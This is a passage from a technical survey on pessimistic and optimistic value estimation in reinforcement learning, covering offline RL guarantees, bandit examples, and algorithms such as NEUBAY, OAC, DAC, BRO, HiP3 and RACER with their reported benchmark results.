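The first two terms are small if the agent has a fairly accurate estimate of just one good option, but the last term is small only if the agent doesn't badly overestimate any option. Overestimates therefore do much more harm than underestimates, and a penalty reduces overestimates while increasing underestimates. Buckman and colleagues argue that overestimation is likely to be a common problem in practice, because most tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to evaluate them all.

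### The guarantee, step by step

The proof is simplest for a bandit. Suppose that each estimate is within b of the true value, where b can differ between actions, and that the agent takes the action with the highest value of estimate minus b. Then

true value of chosen action ≥ its estimate − its b
≥ best action's estimate − best action's b
≥ best action's true value − 2 × best action's b

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within b of the truth, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the highest bound. If the best action is worth 10 and its b is 1, its estimate is at least 9 and its bound at least 8. The agent takes a different action only if that action's bound is at least as high, so it gets at least 8. This limit on the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this short proof in *On the Optimality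 of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and describe the result as folklore.

Jin and colleagues extend it to tasks with H steps, using pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ, and clips the result to the range of possible values. It then picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it processes the previous step.

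The proof assumes that Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step. Define the gap at a state and action as

gap = (true average of reward + agent's value for the next state) − (agent's penalised estimate)

The estimate was off by at most Γ before the agent subtracted Γ, so the gap lies between 0 and 2Γ. Clipping does not change this. Let V* be the true value of the best policy from the starting state, V the true value of the learned policy, and W the agent's own estimate. The loss is

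V* − V = (V* − W) + (W − V)

The second bracket, W − V, compares the agent's estimate with what its policy really earns. At the first step, the estimate is too low by the gap there plus any shortfall in the agent's value for the next state. The same holds at every later step, so W − V equals minus the sum of the average gaps along the learned policy's path. No gap is negative, so W − V is at most zero.

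The first bracket concerns the best policy. W is the highest penalised estimate at the start, so it is at least as high as the estimate for the best policy's action. Following that policy to the end in the same way shows that V* − W is at most the sum of the average gaps along its path. Each gap is at most 2Γ, so

loss ≤ 2 × (sum of the average penalties along the best policy's path)

Without a penalty, the second bracket could be large because the agent would choose its path using the same noisy data that produced the errors. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The penalty eliminates it and leaves only the uncertainty about the best policy's path.

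The total penalty in this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for critics that share a target. If the best policy takes ten steps with a penalty of 0.03 at each, the loss is at most 0.6. The theorem is consistent with the finding that a shared penalty can turn into a bonus, because if Γ covers every error, even a raised value cannot exceed what the policy earns.

### What the data and the penalty must provide

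Given the state and action, the rewards and next states in the records must occur with the same probabilities as in the environment where the agent will act. The person or program that collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, as long as the choices depended only on information in the records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier, and the records omit how the patients looked, the drug will appear more effective than it is, and a penalty for scarce data will not correct this.

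The data must also cover the states and actions that the best policy, or at least a good one, visits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this single-policy coverage, in contrast to the all-policy coverage that methods without pessimism need for their guarantees. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by a coefficient C\*, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If a pair makes up 10% of the best policy's visits but 1% of the records, C\* is at least 10. If the best policy needs an action that the data never contain, C\* is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

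The data need not cover other paths, so the agent can learn from mostly bad data. Buckman and colleagues compare a penalised agent with an imitator that copies the average behaviour in a dataset. If someone adds many random runs to a few expert runs, the imitator gets worse, but the penalised agent still behaves much like the expert.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the error at every state and action at once, including those with very few records. It should also be no larger than necessary, because the bound on the loss grows with it. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Jin and colleagues give a penalty Γ that is large enough. It is a multiplier β times the standard deviation of a Bayesian estimate, so subtracting it gives a lower confidence bound. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, Γ is β/√(n + 1).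 Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor that depends on d, H and the logarithm of the amount of data.

No such proof exists for the spread of an ordinary ensemble of neural networks, which tends to understate the error when the networks share their data. Buckman and colleagues show what an undersized penalty costs. If the agent subtracts only a fraction α of the full uncertainty, their bound for a policy comparable to the best one becomes

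(1 + α) × (uncertainty about that policy) + (1 − α) × (largest uncertainty about any policy)

Suppose these uncertainties are 0.1 and 5. The bound is 5.1 with no penalty (α = 0), 2.65 with half the penalty (α = 0.5) and 0.2 with the full penalty (α = 1). Half the penalty therefore leaves about half the exposure to the least certain policy. Buckman and colleagues still expect the best α to be between 0 and 1 in general. The bound cannot show this because it describes the worst case and never increases as α rises to 1.

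### A penalty based on variance

A simple penalty, called Hoeffding-style after the inequality behind it, uses only the number of records, n, and the largest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the penalty is about 100/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is often far too large, because the value of the next state rarely varies over the whole range.

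A Bernstein-style penalty replaces the largest possible value with the standard deviation of the next state's value. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 50 or one worth 52, so the standard deviation is 1. With 10,000 records, the Hoeffding-style penalty is 1, while the Bernstein-style penalty is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The Bernstein-style penalty is a standard error, like the spread for the coin arm in the earlier example, so it shrinks towards zero as records accumulate.

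The agent estimates the standard deviation from the same records, and the estimate may be too low if a few records look alike by luck. Chi and colleagues therefore also set a minimum penalty of roughly the largest possible value divided by n. In the example, this minimum is 1 with 100 records and 0.01 with 10,000. Because it shrinks faster than 1/√n, it matters mainly when data are scarce.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the resulting guarantee an intrinsic bound because its main term depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path and how much the next step's outcome varies there. An environment with little randomness along that path is therefore easier to learn from.

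With this penalty, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most of the order of

S × C\* / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

where S is the number of states. Chi and colleagues also present a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can need substantially fewer records in the worst case. Halving ε quadruples the requirement, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

The formula shows how the penalty should vary between actions, but designers can't easily take its size from the theory. Chi and colleagues give 144 as an example value for the constant inside the square root. With a million records in total, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 (which sets the allowed chance of failure), the variance term is about 58 standard errors. For an action with 10,000 records, the minimum penalty would be about 66, in a problem where no value exceeds 100. Practical algorithms use much smaller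 multipliers, so they give up the guarantee.

### Pessimism, neutrality and optimism in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues question whether such guarantees make pessimism the best choice. They study bandits with fixed data and give each arm the score

average payoff + α/√n

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound (LCB), zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound (UCB). Up to a limit on the size of α, every rule in this family provably has a worst-case loss within a factor of the lowest that any algorithm can achieve, and that factor grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

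The worst case is the same for all three because it depends on the arm with the fewest records. A pessimistic agent misses that arm if it is the best one, an optimistic agent may take it if it is bad, and in both cases the loss is of the order of 1/√n for that arm. The bound of Jin and colleagues is consistent with this, because it becomes just as weak when the arm with the fewest records is the best one.

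Different rules can still perform very differently on the same problem. Suppose five arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.1, and the reward is otherwise 0. The dataset contains 10,000 pulls of each arm in one group and one pull of each arm in the other. An adjustment of 2/√n changes the scores by 0.02 for arms pulled 10,000 times and by 2 for arms pulled once. The table shows the average reward of the arm that each rule picks.

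| Well-covered arms | LCB | Plain average | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five good ones | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| The five bad ones | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

LCB always picks a well-covered arm and UCB always picks a poorly covered one, so LCB succeeds only when the data cover the good arms well, and UCB only when they cover them poorly. When the data cover the good arms, choosing the arm with the highest average reward fails if any of the five bad arms gave a reward of 1 on its only pull, which has a 41% chance. This is a numerical version of an example by Xiao and colleagues, who confirmed the pattern in simulations with 100 arms. LCB did best when the data contained many pulls of a good arm, and UCB did best when the data contained few pulls of the best arms and many of the others.

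They also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. The proof uses two mirror-image bandits with different best arms. A rule that favours one arm does very well on the bandit where that arm is better and worse on the other, and no single rule can do as well on each bandit as the rule that favours its better arm.

This theorem is weaker evidence against a universal rule than it seems, because it compares ratios of losses that can be tiny. With 100 pulls of each arm, the arms in the proof have average rewards of 1 and 0, and the noise on each pull has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the arm with the higher observed average is wrong less than once in a trillion times. A rule that favours the better arm by one standard error is wrong about 200 times less often, but the difference is too small to notice. The example with two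 groups of arms is stronger evidence because its losses are large.

### Reasons to favour the lower bound anyway

Xiao and colleagues give two arguments for LCB. One counts how often each rule has the better guarantee. Suppose that the data cover m of k arms thoroughly, chosen at random, and contain one pull of each of the others. LCB can then promise roughly the payoff of the best covered arm, while UCB can promise only that of the worst uncovered arm. UCB has the better guarantee only if the covered arms are exactly the m worst. The chance of this is

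m! × (k − m)! / k!

With two arms, one of them covered, this is 1/2, so neither rule has an advantage. With ten arms, five of them covered, it is 1/252. This argument compares upper bounds on the loss, but simulations of the actual losses gave a similar result. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which LCB did best quickly approached 100%.

The argument depends on the covered arms being chosen at random. A company's records usually contain many actions that its staff thought were good, which favours LCB even more. If the records come from a consistently bad policy, however, the count provides no useful information.

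The other argument scores the rules differently, dividing the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to predict the best arm's value if one already knew which arm was best. By this measure, LCB comes within a factor of about √(log n) of the optimum, where n is the total number of records, while the relative loss of UCB and the plain average can grow without limit.

This criterion gives less weight to losses when the best arm has few records, which is when LCB fails. Someone who cares about missing a good but rarely tried action would have no reason to adopt it. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the criterion as a way to characterise pessimism, which helps when the data contain enough information to predict the best arm's value.

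### Averaging over models without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that uses no penalty. Like the Bayes-optimal agent described earlier, the agent maximises its average return over many plausible models of the environment. Its memory lets it work out during an episode which model fits and adjust its behaviour.

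The first example has two arms. The dataset contains only pulls of one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. In an ensemble trained on these data, the members' value estimates differed about ten times as much for the untried arm as for the known one. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the agent always chooses the known arm, whatever the true value of the other.

The agent without a penalty tries the unknown arm during the episode and then commits to the arm that seems better. Suppose an episode has 100 pulls, and the agent uses ten of them on the unknown arm before correctly choosing the better one. If the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, the agent collects 46 on average, compared with 50 from pulling only the known arm. If the probability is 0.9, it collects 90 on average. In their experiment, Ni and colleagues also found a slight loss when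 the unknown arm was worse and a clear gain when it was better.

The gain comes from new experience during deployment, which corrects an overestimate just as it does for an agent that explores. The user has to be able to tolerate these trials. Ten disappointing pulls on a slot machine cost little, but one bad trial may be unacceptable in medicine or driving. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where a bad trial would be unacceptable.

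Their full algorithm, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), trains an ensemble of 100 models and generates imagined experience from one of them at a time. It needs another way to control overestimation, and uses long imagined sequences for this. After an imagined sequence of h steps, the training target is

(discounted imagined rewards for h steps) + γ^h × (critic's value estimate at the end)

Overestimation comes mainly from the critic's estimate, and a longer imagined sequence gives that estimate less weight. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 steps and less than 0.01 after 512. NEUBAY typically plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, while earlier methods kept imagined sequences short because the models' errors build up.

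NEUBAY uses disagreement between its models as a stopping rule instead of a penalty. It ends an imagined sequence when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues made this rule stricter, which shortened the sequences, the critic overestimated severely and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5. NEUBAY also normalises the signals inside each model to keep predictions from growing out of control. *A Tutorial* (2025) mentions normalisation as a possible substitute for some of the usual restraints on critics.

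Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and describe it as competitive with leading conservative methods. It set the best average score on 7 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. The table compares its average scores with those of the strongest competitor they name for each group of datasets. For the robotic hand and the ant mazes, this is the best competitor that also learns a model of the environment.

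| Group of datasets | NEUBAY | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Calling the method "competitive" is fair for the first group but generous for the ant mazes. The method did worst on medium-quality data that covered a narrow range of behaviour, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. It was among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with broader coverage and on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets. This roughly fits the bandit example, in which averaging helps most when the recorded behaviour is poor.

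Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct comparison because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. On the D4RL locomotion datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one dataset from a moderately skilled hopping robot, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the ant mazes where NEUBAY had some success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

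Each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty, and an offline agent cannot find the right one by trial and error. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the methods they compared against were tuned the same way, but the scores therefore overstate what a user with only a dataset could expect.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

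Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic agents can behave well even when their rewards are meaningless. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

On the hopping robot, the pessimistic algorithm ATAC often used these wrong rewards to learn policies that did much better than the policy that collected the data, and better than an agent that imitated the data. Some outperformed policies trained on the true rewards. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

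Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent gives low values to anything outside the dataset, so it favours actions that keep it within the data for as long as possible. They call this a survival instinct. In the hopping data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so only runs without a fall are long. Even if all rewards are zero, the agent favours actions that lead to long recorded runs, because a fall leads to states with no data. It therefore has to stay upright, and a robot that stays upright usually also moves forward.

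In the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the records of the final step before each fall from the hopping and walking robots' data. If the data had marked a fall as the end of all future reward, an agent with reversed rewards might have learned to fall early to avoid further losses.

A theorem supports the explanation. If the data cover the best policy and the agent is pessimistic enough, the learned policy is nearly optimal when either the rewards are correct or the data have a "positive bias". Positive bias means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong rewards also does well on the true ones. Data from a perfect expert are an extreme case, because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert.

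The effect disappeared for a running robot called HalfCheetah, as the theory predicts. Every episode in its data lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying within the data does not favour good running. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. For the hopping and walking robots, wrong rewards did more harm when the data came from many different policies, because such data contained many ways to survive, both good and bad. More varied data can therefore make an agent worse if its rewards are unreliable, although they help when the rewards are correct.

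Pessimism does not explain every result. The decision transformer, which learns to continue recorded sequences, performed almost the same whatever the rewards, possibly because it does not explicitly maximise them. CQL is designed to lower value estimates, yet it failed almost completely on the walking robot with wrong rewards.

Many benchmark results for penalised ensembles come from the same hopping and walking robots, where an agent can score well by staying close to the data. A high score on these robots is therefore not enough to show that a method estimates values well. Li and colleagues did not test MSG or the many-critic version of SAC, so the size of the effect for those methods is unknown.

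Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. They measure a dataset's bias by dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the score of the worst agent trained on wrong rewards. If the best achievable score is 100 and that agent scores 80, the bias is 100/20 = 5. If it scores 50, the bias is 2. When the bias is high, a good score on the dataset is little evidence that an agent uses its rewards.

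The same mechanism lets an agent learn safe behaviour from filtered data. Li and colleagues removed all unsafe steps from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. In preliminary tests, these agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved circling, where they were less safe. But an agent trained only on data from speeding drivers may keep speeding even if its reward correctly penalises speeding, because driving slowly would take it outside the data.

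## What does the penalty cost an agent that still has to explore?

An agent that learns by acting gets data only about the actions it takes. If a lower confidence bound steers it away from an action, the critics get no new data about that action, so their estimates still differ and the penalty remains. A good action whose value was uncertain early on may therefore go untried indefinitely. Several algorithms avoid this by using an upper bound to gather experience and a lower bound to learn from it. Some recent critics seem to work without the lower bound. But if a mistake could wreck the machine, the penalty may be there to keep the agent away from the unknown.

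### A good arm that the agent never tries again

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machine arms. It scores each arm by its average payoff so far minus 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. Arm A pays 0.5 on average, and the agent has pulled it 100 times. Arm B pays 0.8 on average, and the agent has pulled it once, for a payoff of 0.8.

| Arm | Average payoff | Pulls | LCB | UCB |
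|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The agent pulls A. Further pulls raise A's bound towards 0.5, while B's bound stays at −0.2, so the agent never returns to B. It loses 0.3 per round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds. Its averages for A and B are both correct, so the whole loss comes from the penalty. If the penalty were multiplied by β, the agent would choose B for any β below 1/3. An agent that adds 1/√n instead of subtracting it tries B at once.

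An optimistic agent can also be wrong, but it corrects its estimate by pulling the arm again. Suppose B is really worth 0.2 and its first pull was lucky. If every later pull yields 0.2, B's upper bound falls below A's after about nine more pulls, which together yield 2.7 less reward than pulling A would have. The pessimistic agent's mistake loses 0.3 in every round for as long as it plays.

A bonus of 1/√n does not always prevent the trap. If B's first pull had given a reward of −0.5, its upper bound would be 0.5, and A's would always stay slightly higher. Standard UCB rules increase the bonus slowly with the total number of rounds, so every arm is eventually tried again.

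Random actions can also get a pessimistic agent unstuck, but slowly. If it picks an arm at random in 1% of rounds, it pulls B about once every 200 rounds. B needs nine more pulls before its lower bound overtakes A's, so the agent takes about 1,800 rounds to switch and loses about 540 in reward. An agent that uses a neural network can sometimes escape without trying B, because experience with similar actions can change its estimate for an untried one. With continuous actions, however, the policy can also become too narrow to sample the better ones.

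### A policy that settles on a false peak

Ciosek and colleagues call this problem pessimistic underexploration. In SAC, the policy for a single motor is roughly a normal distribution over actions. Training moves its mean towards actions with a higher lower bound and narrows the distribution around a peak in that bound. If the true value has no peak there, the agent needs to try distant actions to discover the error, but a narrow policy rarely does. Suppose the better actions start two standard deviations to one side of the mean, so the agent tries one about once in 44 steps. If the policy narrows to half its width, those actions are four standard deviations away, and the agent tries one about once in 30,000 steps.

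SAC's reward for randomness keeps the policy from narrowing to a single action, but it does not direct exploration to places where the bound is wrong. The policy also samples equally on both sides of its mean, which wastes effort because the mean has usually moved from one side, where the policy has already tried the actions.

Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower bound around the policy for six states from SAC's training on a simulated four-legged robot, and presented one of the plots as an example of the problem. The plots show that a policy can narrow around a peak in the bound, but they don't show how often such peaks are false because they leave out the true values.

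Their remedy, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses a separate policy to gather experience. At each step, it works as follows:

- It computes an upper bound from two critics' estimates.
- It finds the direction in which this bound rises most steeply from the learned policy's mean action.
- It shifts the mean in that direction, up to a limit on how much the two policies may differ, and samples an action.

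The critics' targets and the learned policy still use lower bounds. The upper bound affects them only by changing which experience the agent collects, and that experience can correct a false peak without adding optimism to the targets. For a single motor, the shift is a fixed multiple of the learned policy's standard deviation. The shift therefore shrinks when the policy becomes very narrow, so OAC still depends partly on SAC's reward for randomness.

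On the Humanoid task, in which a simulated human body learns to walk, OAC scored 5033 ± 147 and SAC 4586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), a gain of about 10%. Both agents made four training updates per step. The researchers tuned OAC's settings only on the other four tasks, yet its gains there were smaller or unclear. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on the four-legged robot, reached a high final score on the hopping robot, and matched SAC on the walking robot. Results on HalfCheetah varied too much to compare.

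The comparison with SAC does not isolate the effect of optimism, because OAC also trained its policy with more pessimism. Its β was 2.54 on Humanoid, whereas SAC's minimum of two critics corresponds to a β of 1. A better test changed only how OAC chose the shift, using the lower bound instead of the upper one. This hurt performance on Humanoid, the hardest task, but made little or no difference on the others, so optimism seems to have helped mainly on Humanoid.

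An upper bound is useful only if it is reasonably accurate. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the trade-off between overestimating enough to explore and overestimating so much that the values mislead. They found that estimation error was a much greater problem with deep networks than in small tasks where the values are stored in a table.

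### Choosing between the two attitudes, or keeping both

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the degree of pessimism during training. It uses a bandit to choose β from a short list of values, favouring those that lead to high rewards per episode (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, 2024). If strong pessimism keeps the agent on a poor policy, TOP can switch to a lower β. Other rules set β from the critics' measured errors.

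TOP uses the β it chooses to train the policy, so β affects how the agent learns as well as what it tries. The same β applies to every state, so the agent cannot be more cautious in some states than in others. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler schedule for training against an adversary, with more optimism early on and more caution later.

*On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2024) presents Dual Actor-Critic (DAC), which trains a pessimistic policy network and an optimistic one. The pessimistic network maximises a lower bound, supplies the actions for the critics' targets and is used for evaluation. The optimistic network maximises an upper bound and gathers the experience. OAC can only follow the local slope of the upper bound, whereas a separate network can learn to reach a more distant maximum.

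The two policies must not differ too much. The targets need value estimates for the pessimistic policy's actions, and if the optimistic policy never takes similar actions, errors in those estimates go uncorrected, as they do when learning from a fixed dataset. DAC therefore penalises the difference between the policies and aims to keep it near a set level. It raises the penalty and lowers the optimism when the policies differ too much, and does the reverse when they differ too little.

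On 21 simulated tasks that involved moving or handling objects, DAC with two training updates per step matched a version of SAC that made 16 and periodically reset its networks. With 16 updates and resets, DAC reached that SAC version's final score in about half as many steps. The next table shows scores, relative to the full algorithm, on 15 tasks when Nauman and Cygan removed parts of DAC.

| Version | 2 updates per step | 16 updates per step |
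|---|---|---|
| Full DAC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One optimistic policy instead of two | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| No penalty on the difference between policies | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Fixed optimism and fixed difference penalty | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Relying on a single optimistic policy did the most harm, which supports keeping a pessimistic policy for the targets. The automatic adjustment mattered much less. The second policy network made training about 15% slower than with SAC.

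### Moving from fixed data to live interaction

Some agents learn from a fixed dataset, then continue training in a live environment. Pessimism helps in the first phase but can restrict exploration in the second, because the policy has learned to stay close to the data. NEUBAY avoids this conflict by leaving out the penalty and testing unfamiliar actions during deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes keeping several policies with different degrees of pessimism and choosing between them later.

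The motivating experiment compared four policies trained on the same data. The most optimistic maximised the reward predicted by a learned model of the environment, the most pessimistic minimised the model's uncertainty, and the other two were in between. The most pessimistic policy did best when live training continued on the same task, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the task's physics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four settings.

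The resulting algorithm, HiP3, treats predicted reward and low uncertainty as separate goals. It builds a pool of policies that balance the two differently. Before live training, it runs the policies on the new task and keeps the best few. At every step after that, a bandit algorithm uses the current state to choose which policy acts, and HiP3 trains only that policy further. The bandit algorithm uses an upper confidence bound, so it sometimes tries a policy whose usefulness in that kind of state is still unclear.

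HiP3 was tested on 12 datasets from simulated robots, with 100,000 live steps each. Scores are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, trained live from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL, pretrained on the data | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC, pretrained on the data | 59.6 | 44.9 |

MBPO beat the two other pretrained methods on average without using the recorded data. Behaviour learned from that data may have hindered the other two, but MBPO, unlike them, also learns a model of the environment, which may explain its lead.

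Comparisons between versions of HiP3 are more informative. Replacing the pool with a single policy lowered the average score on all 12 changed tasks. The agent also drew on several policies in the pool, since its most frequently chosen one acted in only 42% of steps on average. On four of the changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a version whose pool came from five fixed weightings of reward and uncertainty. The way HiP3 builds its pool therefore mattered, as well as the number of policies.

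The initial ranking uses some trials on the new task, which may be undesirable if trials are risky. When HiP3 ranked the policies from recorded data instead, the average on the same four tasks fell only to 78.4, but performance still dropped at the start of live training. The pool also depends on the learned model, so a policy that looks cautious under a badly biased model may not be cautious in reality.

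### Do well-regularised critics need the penalty?

All of these methods except NEUBAY keep some pessimism, in most cases because it limits overestimation. Regularisation, which constrains a network to prevent extreme outputs or overfitting, may limit overestimation without discouraging exploration. One form, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard range.

Nauman and colleagues tested this with 64 variants of SAC on 14 simulated tasks. They combined three ways of setting the critics' pessimism, including TOP and the minimum of two critics, with general methods for stabilising networks. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. In agents that used general regularisation, adding pessimism often worsened performance. TOP was an exception and did well on DeepMind Control, a suite of simulated movement tasks.

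The best kind of regularisation depended on the task. Layer normalisation was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly in MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. Spectral normalisation worked better there. A designer who removes the penalty therefore still has to replace it with regularisation that suits the task.

BRO, which Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues introduced in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), goes further by removing the penalty on disagreement between critics. It uses the mean of their estimates instead of the minimum, so β is 0, and gathers experience with a separate optimistic policy, as DAC does. Its critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size for SAC. BRO stabilises them with layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights and periodic resets.

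On 40 tasks, BRO outperformed the leading earlier methods. It was the first algorithm without a learned model of the environment to come close to the best possible performance on the hard dog and humanoid tasks. Restoring the minimum of two critics was one of the three changes that hurt BRO's performance most, along with shrinking the critics and making only one training update per step.

On the dog tasks, BRO relied heavily on its network design. With the regularised critics, its average value estimate was 58 and its final score was 764. With ordinary networks in the same algorithm, the average estimate reached about 120,000, although no episode can earn more than 1,000, and the score was 167. Removing the minimum from an agent with ordinary networks could therefore cause severe overestimation and poor performance.

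Disagreement between value estimates was still useful in BRO, but as an exploration bonus. The optimistic policy improved performance by around 10% with standard-sized critics, but no longer helped with critics of 26 million parameters. The researchers suggest that very large networks reduce the need for specialised techniques, although their experiments do not establish why.

The evidence against pessimistic targets is fairly strong for simulated control, where the agent can keep collecting data and a fall does little harm. It comes from overlapping research teams that included DAC's lead author. We can infer little from this evidence about learning from fixed datasets.

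### When a crash is expensive

The case for optimism, like the case for NEUBAY's trials of unfamiliar actions, depends on mistakes doing little harm. In the bandit example, if one bad pull of B destroyed the agent with 1,000 rounds left, it would lose the reward of 500 that A would have given. Such an agent has good reason to avoid B, even though B may be the better arm.

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) faced this problem with a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast outdoors. Crashes and rollovers can damage the car, and someone has to set it upright. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns. RACER pools these distributions and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of the result, which penalises both chance and ignorance without subtracting a spread.

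Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 for certain, and another predicts 10 with probability 0.8 and a crash worth −50 with probability 0.2. Their means are 10 and −2, so a lower confidence bound with β = 1 would be −2. Pooling the two distributions gives the crash a probability of 0.1, so the CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases, is −50. Averaging the two critics' separate CVaRs would give −20. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never gives a higher value than this average, so disagreement can only make the agent more cautious. In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger, but this lowered the CVaR sharply.

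RACER also limits the car to low speeds at first and raises the limit only when the critics' uncertainty is low at speeds near it. This can avoid the trap in the bandit example, because driving just below the limit provides data about slightly higher speeds, which can reduce uncertainty there without a large jump in speed.

In the outdoor test, RACER had two failures during training, both at low speed, while a SAC-based system had four, two of them above 2 metres per second. RACER's final speed was also higher, 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. So few failures are weak evidence on their own. The simulations provide better evidence, with five training runs for each version.

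| Version | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| Without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| Without gradual speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Ignoring epistemic uncertainty increased rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. But even that version had fewer than half as many rollovers as SAC, so much of the improvement came from other parts of the method, such as aversion to aleatoric uncertainty and the speed limits. Ignoring epistemic uncertainty reduced final speed only on flat ground.

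The more cautious learner ended up driving faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest this happened because crashes produce extreme training targets, which use up the critics' capacity and distort their other estimates. The car drove faster when the learner focused on roughly the worst 10% of outcomes, but much slower when it was more cautious still and focused on the worst 5% or less.

RACER needs a set of actions that the designer already knows to be fairly safe, such as driving slowly. It reduces failures but does not eliminate them, so Stachowicz and Levine do not claim that it guarantees safety for full-size vehicles.

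### Cautious about chance, optimistic about ignorance

An agent can be averse to known risks and still explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In its maze, a short path to the goal passes a cell that may contain a guard. This path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while a longer path always costs 4.

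The limit was an average cost of 5 over the worst 5% of episodes. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, but its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20. The long path is therefore the right choice for a risk-averse agent. An existing risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, often took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long path and not exploring it enough to correct the estimate.

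The ORAC algorithm adds an exploration policy, modelled on OAC's, that favours actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. The cost estimate is still a CVaR, so ORAC remains averse to random variation in cost, but it assumes a lower cost where its critics disagree. It also lowers the learned weight on cost when this optimistic estimate is below the limit and raises it when the estimate is above. If the weight is 3 and the limit is 5, an estimate of 4 lowers the weight to 2, while an estimate of 7 raises it to 5.

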